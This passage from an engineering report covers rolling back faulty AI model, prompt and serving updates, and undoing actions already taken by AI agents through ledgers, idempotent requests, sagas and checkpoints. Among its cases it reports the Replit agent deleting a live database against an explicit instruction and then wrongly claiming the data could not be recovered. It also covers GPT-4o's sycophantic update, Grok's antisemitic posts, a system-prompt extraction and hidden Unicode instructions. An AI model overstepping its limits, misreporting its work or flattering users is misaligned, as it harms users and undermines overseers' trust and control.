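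The changes also overlapped and affected different users, so together they looked like a vague decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

Anthropic has since promised several controls:

- More of its staff will use exactly the same version as the public.
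- Its code review tool will see related repositories.
- Every change to Claude Code's system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations on each model, and engineers will test the effect of each line.
- Instructions meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- Changes that might reduce intelligence will have a waiting period, broader evaluations and a gradual release.

A gradual release would not necessarily have revealed the second bug. A 30-minute canary could not have detected it, because the bug appeared only after a user had been away for more than an hour. In a longer canary, the fault would have been clearest in a comparison limited to resumed sessions. Wider evaluations seem a better remedy for the prompt instruction, because its effect was more diffuse.

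### When the provider changes the model

An operator that rents a model may receive an update without asking for one. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a measurement of GPT-4 in 2023, when the share of its generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% in three months. Correct code surrounded by extra text would fail this test, so the drop does not show that the model became that much worse at programming. Either way, an operator's service that ran the code automatically would have broken.

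Version pinning, where the provider offers it, gives the operator some control over updates. The operator names a specific version of the model in each request instead of a general name that may later refer to a newer one. The operator can then test the new version, run its own canary and choose when to switch. Pinning only postpones an update, because providers eventually retire old versions. The provider can also still change the surrounding software, and faults in serving code and routing caused the problems with Claude in 2025.

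Chishti and colleagues recommend writing down what the application needs from the model and testing each kind of risk separately, because a single average could hide a failure in one area. For a coding assistant, they suggest that more than 95% of database code should pass its tests, all structured output should have the right format, and no code should break the security rules. Operators can use these tests to block an update if they have pinned the model. Otherwise the update has already happened, and they can only respond to a failed test by adjusting the prompt or using a fallback.

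Chishti and colleagues tried the method on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Database and authentication code stayed fairly stable between models, but the format of structured data often changed. One model passed every test of a database function one day and failed one of them the next. They thought the provider might have changed the model without announcing it, but the difference could also be chance, since some identical prompts passed in one run and failed in another. Running the same prompts every day would show how much the results normally vary, making a real change easier to recognise.

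Even a better model usually gets some requests wrong that its predecessor got right. Researchers call these cases negative flips. Sheng and Lu studied five updates to small open models, and the updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of programming tasks, the older models solved 121 to 296 tasks, and the newer versions failed 17 to 40 of those.

Predicting which answers will flip would let an operator send those requests to the old version. Sheng and Lu tested several signs, including low confidence in the new answer and a large difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to the same text. No single sign always worked best, and combining several rarely improved on the best one. Confidence worked well on multiple-choice questions that the old model was known to have answered correctly, but only slightly better than chance without that information,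 which an operator would not have in service.

They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This helps only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong, since the new model would have answered many of those requests correctly. In the one clear success they describe, accuracy on 164 programming tasks rose by 1.8 points, or about three tasks, and they had chosen the sign after seeing the results. For now, an operator is better off testing the most important requests on both versions and keeping the old version for any category of work where the new one does worse.

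### User complaints

Users see failures that no test includes. In the Claude Code case, users were already complaining when Anthropic's evaluations could not yet reproduce the problems. Anthropic said it was able to identify and fix them because people sent feedback or posted reproducible examples.

Complaints are a weak statistical signal. Suppose 2% of the retailer's 1,000 daily bad responses lead to a complaint, and another 20 complaints a day are unrelated to quality. The normal total is then 40 a day, give or take about six. If an update raises bad responses by half, complaints rise to 50, which is hard to tell from an ordinary busy day. Over a week, the total rises from 280 to 350, which is unlikely to be chance. But a 5% canary would receive only about two complaints a day, so the same regression might take more than a month to show. Complaints are therefore more useful after a full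 release than during a canary.

User complaints are not independent of one another. A new model or a popular post can prompt many people to look for faults, and some will mistake an ordinary bad answer for a decline. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in 2023, and that OpenAI denied making significant changes after release. Complaints are also a poor guide to causes. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* reports that users suspected Anthropic of reducing quality to save money, while the company said the models themselves had not regressed.

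OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither the main product measures nor the team's own use showed an immediate problem. The team linked users' feedback to particular conversations and hardware, and examined more than 100 reports a day. It found several smaller faults but no single large cause. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and repeatedly summarizing long conversations reduced accuracy. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-reply affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, too few to change a product-wide average much.

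The investigation may also have missed something. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a developer's self-published account, describes a fault in Codex's public builds that dated from 1 October 2025. The developer reported it on 8 January 2026, more than two months after OpenAI published its findings, and supplied a cause, benchmarks and steps to reproduce it. Few users will provide that much detail, so the operator should automatically attach the model version, product version and a conversation identifier to each complaint. Engineers can then check whether complaints are more common among users of the new version, and replay the same requests on the old one.

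## Rolling back a model, prompt or serving change

When an update harms users, the operator can often stop the harm with a rollback, which returns a component of the service to an earlier version. Engineers can roll back before they know exactly what is wrong. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined how Microsoft's engineers ended severe incidents up to February 2024. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% of incidents with a code fix, which takes time to write and test. They ended twice as many (15.2%) with a rollback. Many of the other incidents probably didn't follow a recent change that engineers could reverse, since 27.2% of incidents came from infrastructure problems such as worn-out processors.

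### How delay adds to the harm

The number of extra bad responses that an update causes is roughly

daily responses × excess failure rate × (days to detect + days to decide + days to revert)

where the excess failure rate is the new version's failure rate minus the old one's. Take a service with 10 million responses a day and an update that raises the failure rate by 2 percentage points, which means 200,000 extra bad responses a day. If the operator needs two days to detect the problem, half a day to decide and one day to revert, users receive 700,000 extra bad responses. Halving the detection time saves 200,000 of them, and halving the reversal time saves 100,000.

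The formula assumes that the update keeps all its traffic until the rollback is complete. If traffic moves back evenly over the last day, that day adds 100,000 bad responses instead of 200,000. A canary release prevents many more bad responses. For a new prompt, Commey suggests a canary release that lasts 24 to 48 hours and receives 5% to 10% of traffic. At 5%, the same fault would cause only 10,000 extra bad responses a day.

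Operators of AI services are often slow to detect harm. People, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. The generative AI incidents also took about 1.7 times as long to bring under control. Almost half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, so mature ones may do better. But users began complaining about the three Claude faults of 2025 in early August, and Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from normal variation until late August.

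The operator can shorten the decision by agreeing in advance how much evidence is enough. Suppose a suspect update either causes 200,000 extra bad responses a day or, if it is working as intended, prevents 20,000. Reverting is the better choice when

p × 200,000 > (1 − p) × 20,000

where p is the probability that the update is harmful. This holds for any p above 1/11, or about 9%, so engineers should not wait for proof if the rollback itself is safe. Some companies revert very readily. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Rollback Is the Product*, reports that Stripe released its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically reversed 1,100 of those releases. Stripe has not said how many of the reversals were false alarms.

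An automatic trigger removes the wait for someone to decide on a rollback, but it needs a suitable threshold. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) tested a trigger for robot software that restored the previous version when performance fell more than 15% below its recent median. The researchers injected three regressions in each of four runs. The trigger raised no false alarms and caught every regression in three runs, but it caught none in the fourth. Each drop in that run stayed within the 15% limit, even though separate tests of the injected regressions had measured losses of 16% to 36%. An operator can look for such misses by injecting regressions before relying on the trigger.

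### Choosing what to reverse

A careful rollback has five steps: confirming the harm, choosing the smallest reversal that will stop it, checking that the old version still works, moving traffic back in stages, and verifying that the failures have stopped.

A rollback will not help if the old version fails just as often when engineers replay the failing requests on it. A replay needs good records. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends logging the model version, prompt, response, retrieved documents and details of each tool call.

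The smallest effective reversal is the one that stops the harm while disturbing the fewest users and features.

| What to reverse | When this is enough | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Feature switch | One feature does the harm, and users can manage without it | Nobody built the switch before the incident |
| Prompt | An edited instruction caused the harm | The old prompt suits a different model |
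| Router | The harm is limited to certain servers or kinds of request | The servers that take over are too few |
| Serving code | The same weights worked well with the older code | Other models also use the faulty code |
| Weights | Training changed the model's behaviour | The old weights take hours to load everywhere |

A switch is usually fastest, but paddo points out that adding one during an outage requires the kind of software release the operator is trying to avoid. Using the router to send only some requests back to the old version works when engineers can tell which requests are affected, but otherwise misses most of the harm. Sheng and Lu tested two warning signs for picking out the riskiest 10% of requests to send to the old model. Even with the better one, they caught only 29% to 40% of the answers that the update had made wrong, depending on the update.

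Serving code can affect several models at once. In August 2025, an update to Anthropic's serving code degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it rolled the code back for that model and then found that Claude Opus 4.0 had the same problem. After rolling back a shared component for one model, engineers should check every other model that uses it.

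Reversing a bad update can be safer than patching it. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly fine-tunes small models (trains them further on new examples). After the system trained a spam filter to catch more spam, the filter blocked too many ordinary messages, and the next correction went too far the other way. On another task, 17 examples meant to fix two remaining errors lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 98.5%, and the system restored the earlier model. If those two errors were the only ones left, the test had about 290 cases, and the drop amounts to roughly two more errors. That could easily be chance, but reverting was still sensible because the new examples had brought no visible gain.

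Before moving traffic back to the old version, engineers should run their most important test cases on it with the current tools and documents. Chen and colleagues describe incidents in which one version of a component used a setting that another version lacked, and a rollback can create the same mismatch.

Returning traffic in stages can be quick. If the update raised failures from 1% to 3%, about 760 graded responses per version are enough to detect the difference. At 10 million responses a day, 5% of traffic supplies that many in just over two minutes, so most of the delay comes from grading the responses and loading the servers. If the failure is severe, the operator should switch the feature off before restoring the old version.

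Running two versions side by side during a staged rollback carries its own risk. paddo describes an eight-and-a-half-hour outage in October 2025 of Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that directs web traffic. Two versions of its control system processed the same valid customer settings, and the result triggered a hidden bug. Microsoft had staged releases and a saved copy of a good configuration, but it had not tested the two versions together.

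To verify the rollback, engineers should check that the failure rate has returned to its earlier level. If the rate was 1% before the change and falls only from 3% to 2% after the rollback, a second cause is probably still present.

### What must be ready beforehand

To roll back a model, an operator that runs its own needs the old weights and enough servers to load them. Suppose a service needs 1,000 servers, and each takes 20 minutes to load a model. With 100 spare servers, engineers can load the old model on those, give them a tenth of the traffic, and reuse the 100 servers this frees. Ten rounds take 200 minutes. With 1,000 spare servers, the rollback takes 20 minutes, but the operator pays for twice as many servers. The operator can compromise by keeping extra servers running the old version for the first few days after an update, when problems are most likely to appear. An operator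 that rents a model can roll back fully only if the provider still offers the old version and the operator's usage allowance for that version covers all its traffic.

The prompts and the code that parses the output must also match the model. When Chishti and colleagues gave the same prompts to several Claude models, Opus 4.5 wrapped some of its output in an extra layer of metadata. Software adapted to expect that layer might fail to read an older model's replies after a rollback. The operator should therefore save the model version, prompt, sampling settings, tool definitions and parsing code as one release and restore them together.

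*AURA* (2026) describes a system that helps engineers find problems in product recommendation software. The system keeps numbered versions of its prompts in a database, so engineers can restore an earlier prompt without a new software release. They also test prompts against past results before upgrading the model.

Retrieval indexes are harder to restore. An index usually stores each document as a list of numbers produced by an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar numbers. If an update changes the embedding model, the old one cannot search the new index, so the operator must keep the old index too. The operator must also keep adding new documents to the old index, or the system may use outdated information after a rollback, such as last month's refund policy.

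### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) reports that a Reddit user said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine.

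The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Reinforcement learning uses reward signals to score a model's responses and makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

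OpenAI's offline tests looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The company then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users, and a version known internally as HH won. Four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article reprinted by Khaleej Times, said users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return each day.

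Some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts, though accounts differ on how specific these were. OpenAI says the testers thought the model "felt" slightly off but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder, summarising the New York Times, reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable user data and later said the release was "the wrong call".

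By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that all users had the older version by late Tuesday.

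The update was therefore fully live for about two days before OpenAI acted, and the rollback finished about two days later. An instant rollback on Monday would have saved only one of those four days. Acting on the testers' doubts could have prevented all the harm. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B results are good.

The prompt change could not remove what the model had learned in training, but it may have removed an instruction that made the problem worse. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the earlier system prompt. That version included an instruction to match the user's tone and "vibe".

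### Grok in July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok can reply publicly to posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to its surrounding code reactivated outdated instructions. Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes without prompting.

According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company noticed the replies the next morning and began investigating. It disabled the function after the update had been live for 16 hours. Engineers then tested the instructions to find which lines were responsible. One was an instruction to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, much like the one Pliny claimed to have found in ChatGPT. xAI removed the outdated code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

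OpenAI kept ChatGPT running with a partial fix while it restored the old model. xAI switched off Grok's replies, which stopped the harm completely but left users without the feature. Switching them off was the better choice for Grok because the replies were abusive and public, and people could still use X without them. xAI also did not need to load a different model, because the fault was in the instructions. However, xAI could have acted faster, because several hours passed between the first sightings and the shutdown.

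The Grok failure also shows that rolling back code can bring back instructions that nobody meant to use again. After a rollback, engineers should read the full prompt that reaches the model, including any parts that other software adds.

### Where rollback fails

The old version may have serious flaws too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the model sycophantic, and The Decoder reports that the March version, which OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic. A rollback can also exchange one flaw for another. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its score on difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. Restoring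 the previous version would probably reduce the errors but bring back the flattery.

Restoring old software can reopen a security hole. Some Unicode characters are invisible on a screen but readable by a model, so an attacker can use them to hide instructions in a request. Chen and colleagues describe a fix at Microsoft that removes these characters before the text reaches the model. If engineers later restored a build from before the fix to solve another problem, they would lose that protection. They should add the fix to the old build before restoring it, or keep such filters in a separate component that a rollback does not change.

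A fault can persist in stored data after a rollback. Future AGI, a company that sells AI monitoring tools, notes that restoring a prompt fixes new conversations, but open ones still contain the earlier wrong answers. Summaries written by the faulty version may also remain in a cache. The operator may need to delete these summaries, warn users in open conversations and quarantine memories saved during the affected period. If faulty outputs have entered the training data, the flaw may return in the next model. Restoring an agent's software does not undo payments and messages it has already sent, so the operator needs to deal with those separately.

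Users may come to depend on a version's behaviour, which makes any replacement disruptive. In the best-known example, which was a withdrawal rather than a rollback, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying subscribers after protests. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* cites a study of nearly 1,500 posts from that period, in which more than a fifth of users called the model a companion. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the app again in February 2026. An operator that rolls back a faulty update after months of use can expect similar resistance, as well as broken software at companies that have built on that version. A few days' notice and a period of access to both versions can help, unless the fault is dangerous.

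A developer cannot roll back a model once it has published the weights, because anyone who downloaded them can keep running them. The developer can still publish a corrected version and warn users.

### When the data have changed

Quality can also fall because of drift, which is a change in users' questions or in the facts, such as when new tax rules take effect. Restoring an older model rarely helps, because its training data are even further out of date. A fault in the incoming data can cause a similar drop in quality. If a supplier starts sending prices in cents instead of dollars, errors will rise, but retraining the model on those prices would teach it the mistake.

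*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* proposes separate rules for retraining a model, alerting staff and rolling back. The system retrains the model only if it has detected drift, at least 70% of the planned training examples have labels, and accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points. If there are signs of drift but not all of these conditions are met, the system alerts staff and keeps the current model.

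A retrained model first receives 20% of traffic and then all of it, while the system keeps scoring the old model for comparison. The system restores the old model if the new one performs clearly worse, does no better than always guessing the most common answer, or is receiving corrupted data. After a rollback caused by corrupted data, the system blocks retraining until the data have been clean for some time or a long waiting period ends. If poor accuracy caused the rollback, the wait is shorter, and a further severe drop in accuracy can end it early.

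The evidence for this framework is mixed. Its designers tested it in simulations on 13 streams of real data, such as electricity and flight records. Eight were unaltered, and five had added drift or corruption. When a retrain counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, the best policy on every stream was one of two simpler ones, which retrained the model either on a fixed schedule or whenever a detector found drift. Removing the canary, and with it the rollback, improved results on 11 of the 13 streams, because the canary had rejected many retrained models that would have done better than the ageing models they were meant to replace. Rollbacks also failed to help on a stream with subtle data corruption, where the framework did worse than both simpler policies.

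The framework did better when retraining was expensive. On four streams, it beat both simpler policies and a model that never changed within a certain range of retraining costs. For a stream of forest data, this was when one retrain cost as much as 146 to 1,706 wrong predictions. If each wrong prediction costs $10, that is about $1,460 to $17,060 per retrain. The separate waiting rules also helped in one test, where accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 62.5% for a single fixed wait. But the designers had built that stream to trigger the rules after an earlier stream failed to, so the result does not show how often the rules would help.

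None of the tests used a language model, and all of them counted every wrong prediction equally. Rollback might be more useful where a bad retrain could cause a few very harmful errors. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* warns that in areas such as credit and health care, an automatic rollback can silently restore a model whose known flaws were the reason for retraining, and it recommends keeping a person involved in those decisions.

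## Undoing what an agent has already done

Rolling back a model or a prompt changes how an agent will behave next, but it does not reverse the payments the agent has made or the records it has altered. Many agent frameworks also offer checkpoints, which are saved copies of the agent's own state, such as its conversation, plan and notes, that the operator can restore. A checkpoint does not include the bank's records or a customer's inbox. If the retailer's agent refunds $80 and the operator then restores it to a point before the refund, the customer still has the money and the agent has no record of sending it.

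Wang and colleagues, who described the agent that renamed its own account, examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Restoring the agent's state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the mistake was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Claude classified the failures. Most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions, which change little in the outside world, so restoring the agent's state may repair a smaller share of failures in agents that move money.

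*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, and found more work on storing and retrieving that information than on controlling or recovering it.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

A reversible action has an inverse that returns the outside system to its earlier state. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a later compensating action can cancel most of its effect. An irreversible action has neither an inverse nor a compensating action.

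| Class | Example | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent changes a delivery address before dispatch | Put the old address back | An entry in the change log |
| Reversible for a time | The agent orders stock from a supplier that allows free cancellation for an hour | Cancel within the hour | Nothing, if the operator acts in time |
| Compensable | The agent charges a card twice | Refund one charge | A bank fee, and a customer who was short of money for days |
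| Irreversible | The agent emails one customer's address to another | None | The other customer knows the address |

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's planned actions on a similar scale from 0 to 1. A person who knows the tools writes down how to undo each action and how much of its effect would remain. A sequence of actions receives the score of its lowest-scoring step, so a plan with nine reversible steps and one irreversible step scores 0.

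Whether a command is reversible can depend on the circumstances. Deleting a table is reversible if a recent backup exists and irreversible if the table was the only copy. A transfer to a customer's account may be reversible until the customer spends the money. The operator should therefore classify each tool by reversibility when connecting it to the agent, and have software recheck the conditions that determine reversibility just before the agent acts.

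### One interrupted payment

Suppose the retailer's agent has to pay a supplier $500 and the connection fails halfway through. The operator can handle this in five steps, all run in ordinary code rather than by the model.

1. Record the intention. Before sending anything, the software writes "pay $500 for invoice 7281" in a ledger that survives a crash, and marks the entry as unfinished.
2. Send the payment with a stable identifier. The software derives the identifier from the invoice number, so every attempt to pay this invoice carries the same one. The bank remembers the identifiers it has seen and pays only once for each. This makes the payment idempotent, meaning that it has the same effect whether the software requests it once or several times.
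3. Lose the reply. The connection drops before the bank's answer arrives. The bank may have paid, or the request may never have reached it.
4. Reconcile. The software asks the bank whether it has a payment with that identifier.
5. Complete, retry or escalate. If the bank has paid, the software marks the entry as complete. If the bank has no such payment, the software sends the request again with the same identifier. If the bank cannot tell, the software waits, asks again and eventually passes the case to a person.

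Without these steps, the agent has to guess whether the payment went through. If it wrongly assumes the payment failed, it pays twice, and if it wrongly assumes the payment succeeded, the supplier goes unpaid.

Retrying a payment safely requires the bank's cooperation. A lookup may find no payment because the first request is still in transit, so a retry needs the original identifier even after a lookup. Some services ignore identifiers or discard them after a time. If a service also offers no way to look up past requests, the operator must look for indirect evidence, such as a change in the account balance, or let a person decide whether to retry.

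### What each safeguard contributes

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, a November 2026 preprint by Song Xu, reports an experiment that separates the effects of these safeguards. Two language models proposed actions for 24 constructed cases, which gave 96 saved responses. The actions were adding an alert, updating a support ticket and changing the status of a case. Xu replayed the responses through several designs of the same agent software while injecting ten kinds of fault, such as a crash after an action took effect but before the software recorded it. A separate log recorded what actually happened in the target system. Xu ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux.

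The full design had a ledger, stable identifiers and reconciliation. The table gives its main results, which were the same on both platforms.

| Outcome | Full design | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The action took effect more than once | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 in each of three simpler designs |
| The action took effect but the ledger had no final record | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 without the ledger features |
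| The software recovered without help | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 without the ledger features |
| The software could not tell whether the action had taken effect | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without reconciliation |

The last row explains the preprint's title. Without reconciliation, the software never repeated an action, but after each of those crashes it could not determine whether the action had happened. In the payment example, the supplier would receive at most $500, but the retailer would not know whether the payment had gone through.

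Xu could not verify in the original trials one type of fault, a lost or delayed reply, so Xu ran a second set. Each simpler design repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, and the full design never did. All the repeats involved alerts and tickets. Status changes never happened twice because the target accepted a change only if the case still had its earlier status. An operator can use a similar condition when a tool does not support identifiers, for example by allowing a full refund only while the order is marked "paid".

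The safeguards in the full design slowed it to about one-seventh the speed of the fastest design (3.0 against 21.5 operations per second on Windows). The full design also marked an action as complete only once evidence of it had been saved, so when Xu made those saves fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. A company that pays a few suppliers an hour would hardly notice the slower speed, but it could matter to one whose agents update thousands of records a minute. Checking authorisation before each action blocked all 100 unauthorised actions that the simplest design let through, with no measurable loss of speed.

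Xu is the sole author of this preprint, which has not been peer-reviewed, and built both the software and the target system. The 7,513 trials reuse the same 24 constructed cases, so they are far from independent. Trials with lost or delayed replies used 12 of the cases, and the full design did better than the simplest one in eight and equally well in four. The general pattern is credible because database engineers have used these mechanisms for decades, but the exact rates may not apply to other systems. The trials also replayed saved responses, so every retry contained the same request, whereas a live model may write a different one.

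### Sagas

A task with several steps can fail after some of them have succeeded. In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing a long database job into a series of short transactions, each paired with a compensating transaction. They called the series a saga. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the steps and C₁, C₂ and so on are their compensations, a failure at step 4 leads to this sequence:

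T₁, T₂, T₃, (T₄ fails), C₃, C₂, C₁

For example, the retailer's agent might reserve a lamp, charge the customer's card and then try to book a courier. If no courier is available, the software refunds the card and then releases the lamp. It undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones.

Others can see a saga's intermediate states. While the agent holds the last lamp, another shopper may see "sold out" and buy one elsewhere, and releasing the lamp will not undo that purchase. Compensating actions can also fail. If each independently works 99% of the time, a saga that needs ten of them will complete them all only about 90% of the time. Each compensating action therefore needs its own ledger entry and stable identifier.

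When the result of a step is unknown, reconciliation has to come before compensation, because refunding a charge that never went through gives money away. The operator can also put irreversible steps last. In this example, the agent should email the customer a delivery date only after the courier has accepted the job.

### STRATUS, SagaLLM and AgentRewind

Several research systems automate this kind of recovery for agents. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of agents that plan and carry out a task together. It records each operation, the model's reasons for it and its links to other operations, and uses these links to determine what a failure affects. If a flight booking fails, for example, it cancels the related hotel and train. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses agents to repair faults in cloud services. According to Kang and colleagues, it carries out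 repairs in short transactions and reverses a transaction when a measure of severity shows that it has made the service worse. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets a stuck agent return to an earlier point and try again.

| System | What it saves | What it restores | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | A checkpoint and a list of the commands carried out | The cloud service, by undoing commands | Each command has a working inverse, and the severity measure reveals harm |
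| SagaLLM | Operations, reasons, dependencies and compensating actions | A consistent state across bookings or other services | The compensating actions are correct, and the services accept them |
| AgentRewind | The agent's context and the changes to its files | Both, to the same moment | The damage is confined to those files, and something tells the agent that it is stuck |

Kang and colleagues report that SagaLLM uses a language model to work out compensating actions when it builds the workflow. An operator should test these actions in advance, because a mistake in one may go unnoticed until a failure occurs. STRATUS works with commands that can often be reversed, such as changing a setting. On two sets of cloud repair problems, its success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents.

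In the AgentRewind experiments, restoring only part of an agent's state worked worse than restoring none of it. Zhuang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks, each with several requirements. After every submission, a program told the agent which requirement it had failed to meet first. The agent completed 62.2% of the tasks when it could only continue from its current state, and 87.8% with AgentRewind. When the system restored the agent's context but not its files, the context described an earlier version of the files, and the agent completed only 43.9% of the tasks.

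In one task, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for reading astronomical data and catalogue some images without altering six deliberately faulty test files. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote those files. An agent that continued after the overwrite could not recreate their exact contents. Another restarted from the beginning after each failure and lost its repairs every time, and none of its 26 restarts succeeded. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the program, kept its repairs and finished the task. All of this took place inside one folder, and AgentRewind cannot undo network requests or calls to other services.

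A rewound agent also needs a summary of why its last attempt failed. Without one, the success rate fell to 51.2%. But the summary can mislead the agent, because some of what it learned before the rewind is no longer true. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the goal, general knowledge about the environment, a history of attempts and the reason for the last failure, but drops claims about the current state. An agent buying stock could keep "this supplier rejects orders above $10,000" but would have to check again whether there were three lamps in its basket. The method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points on three benchmarks. If an agent works with outside services, the summary should also list the payments and messages that the rewind did not undo.

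### Repeated actions and revived permissions

Restoring a checkpoint can itself cause harm, because the restored agent may repeat an action that it no longer remembers. Attaching an identifier to each request prevents this only if the repeated request carries the same identifier as the original. Conventional software sends the same request again, but a language model writes a new one, and small rounding differences in the hardware can change its wording even at a temperature of 0. If the model also writes the identifier, that can change too, and a bank would then process the repeated request as a new payment.

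In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether restoring an agent after it completes an action makes it repeat that action. They used simulated services and ran Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B. The agent repeated the action in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found at least 45 reports of related problems, including duplicate emails and repeated charges. None of the frameworks guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

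Permissions can come back in the same way. Suppose a manager gives an agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data, and the agent uses it. If the operator then restores a checkpoint from just before the deletion, the agent gets the approval back as if it had never been used. A service that checks only whether the approval is genuine will accept it a second time, possibly for a different customer. Zheng and colleagues tried this twice, and it worked both times. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt. Operators should therefore keep a record outside the agent of which permissions have been used or withdrawn, and when the others expire.

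Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy called replay-or-fork. Their design, ACRFence, sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible action. After a restore, a small language model compares each new request with the log. If the request has the same purpose as an earlier one, ACRFence replays the recorded result instead of repeating the action. If the request differs in substance, for instance by naming another recipient, ACRFence blocks it until there is an explicit decision to fork, which means starting a new branch of the task. ACRFence also warns the agent about permissions it has already used.

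Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested an implementation, and the comparing model could make mistakes, such as treating two genuine $500 invoices from one supplier as a single payment or letting a duplicate through as new. Where an action has a natural identifier, such as an invoice number, code can compare the identifiers without using a model. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) sets out precise rules for how agent frameworks should save and resume an agent's work, measures how well five frameworks follow them and supplies a repair.

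### The Replit database deletion

Replit offers an online service in which an AI agent writes and runs software. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application. He reported on X that the agent had deleted the application's live database during a code freeze, although he had told it not to make changes without permission. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

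The agent told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data. He tried one anyway and reported that it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He said that Replit had backups and could restore a whole project with one click, and that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan without changing the code.

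The customer and the company agree that the data were recoverable, though these are their own accounts rather than the findings of an independent investigation. The agent had wrongly described the action as irreversible. A customer who believed the agent might have rebuilt the records by hand or started again with an empty database. After an incident like this, staff should check the backup system itself to find out what is recoverable, just as they would ask the bank about an interrupted payment.

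Before the deletion, an instruction in the conversation was the main protection for the live data, and the agent did not follow it. Separate databases protect the live data even when the agent ignores an instruction, as long as the agent has no password for the live one. Backups have a limit too, because restoring one loses whatever users entered after it was made. With hourly backups, a shop could lose up to an hour of orders.

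Coding agents have caused many other failures during routine work. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) cites a study that examined 16,586 issue reports and confirmed 547 safety failures by coding agents. Of these, 326 were of high or critical severity, and more than 65% happened while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up software.

### Approval or speed

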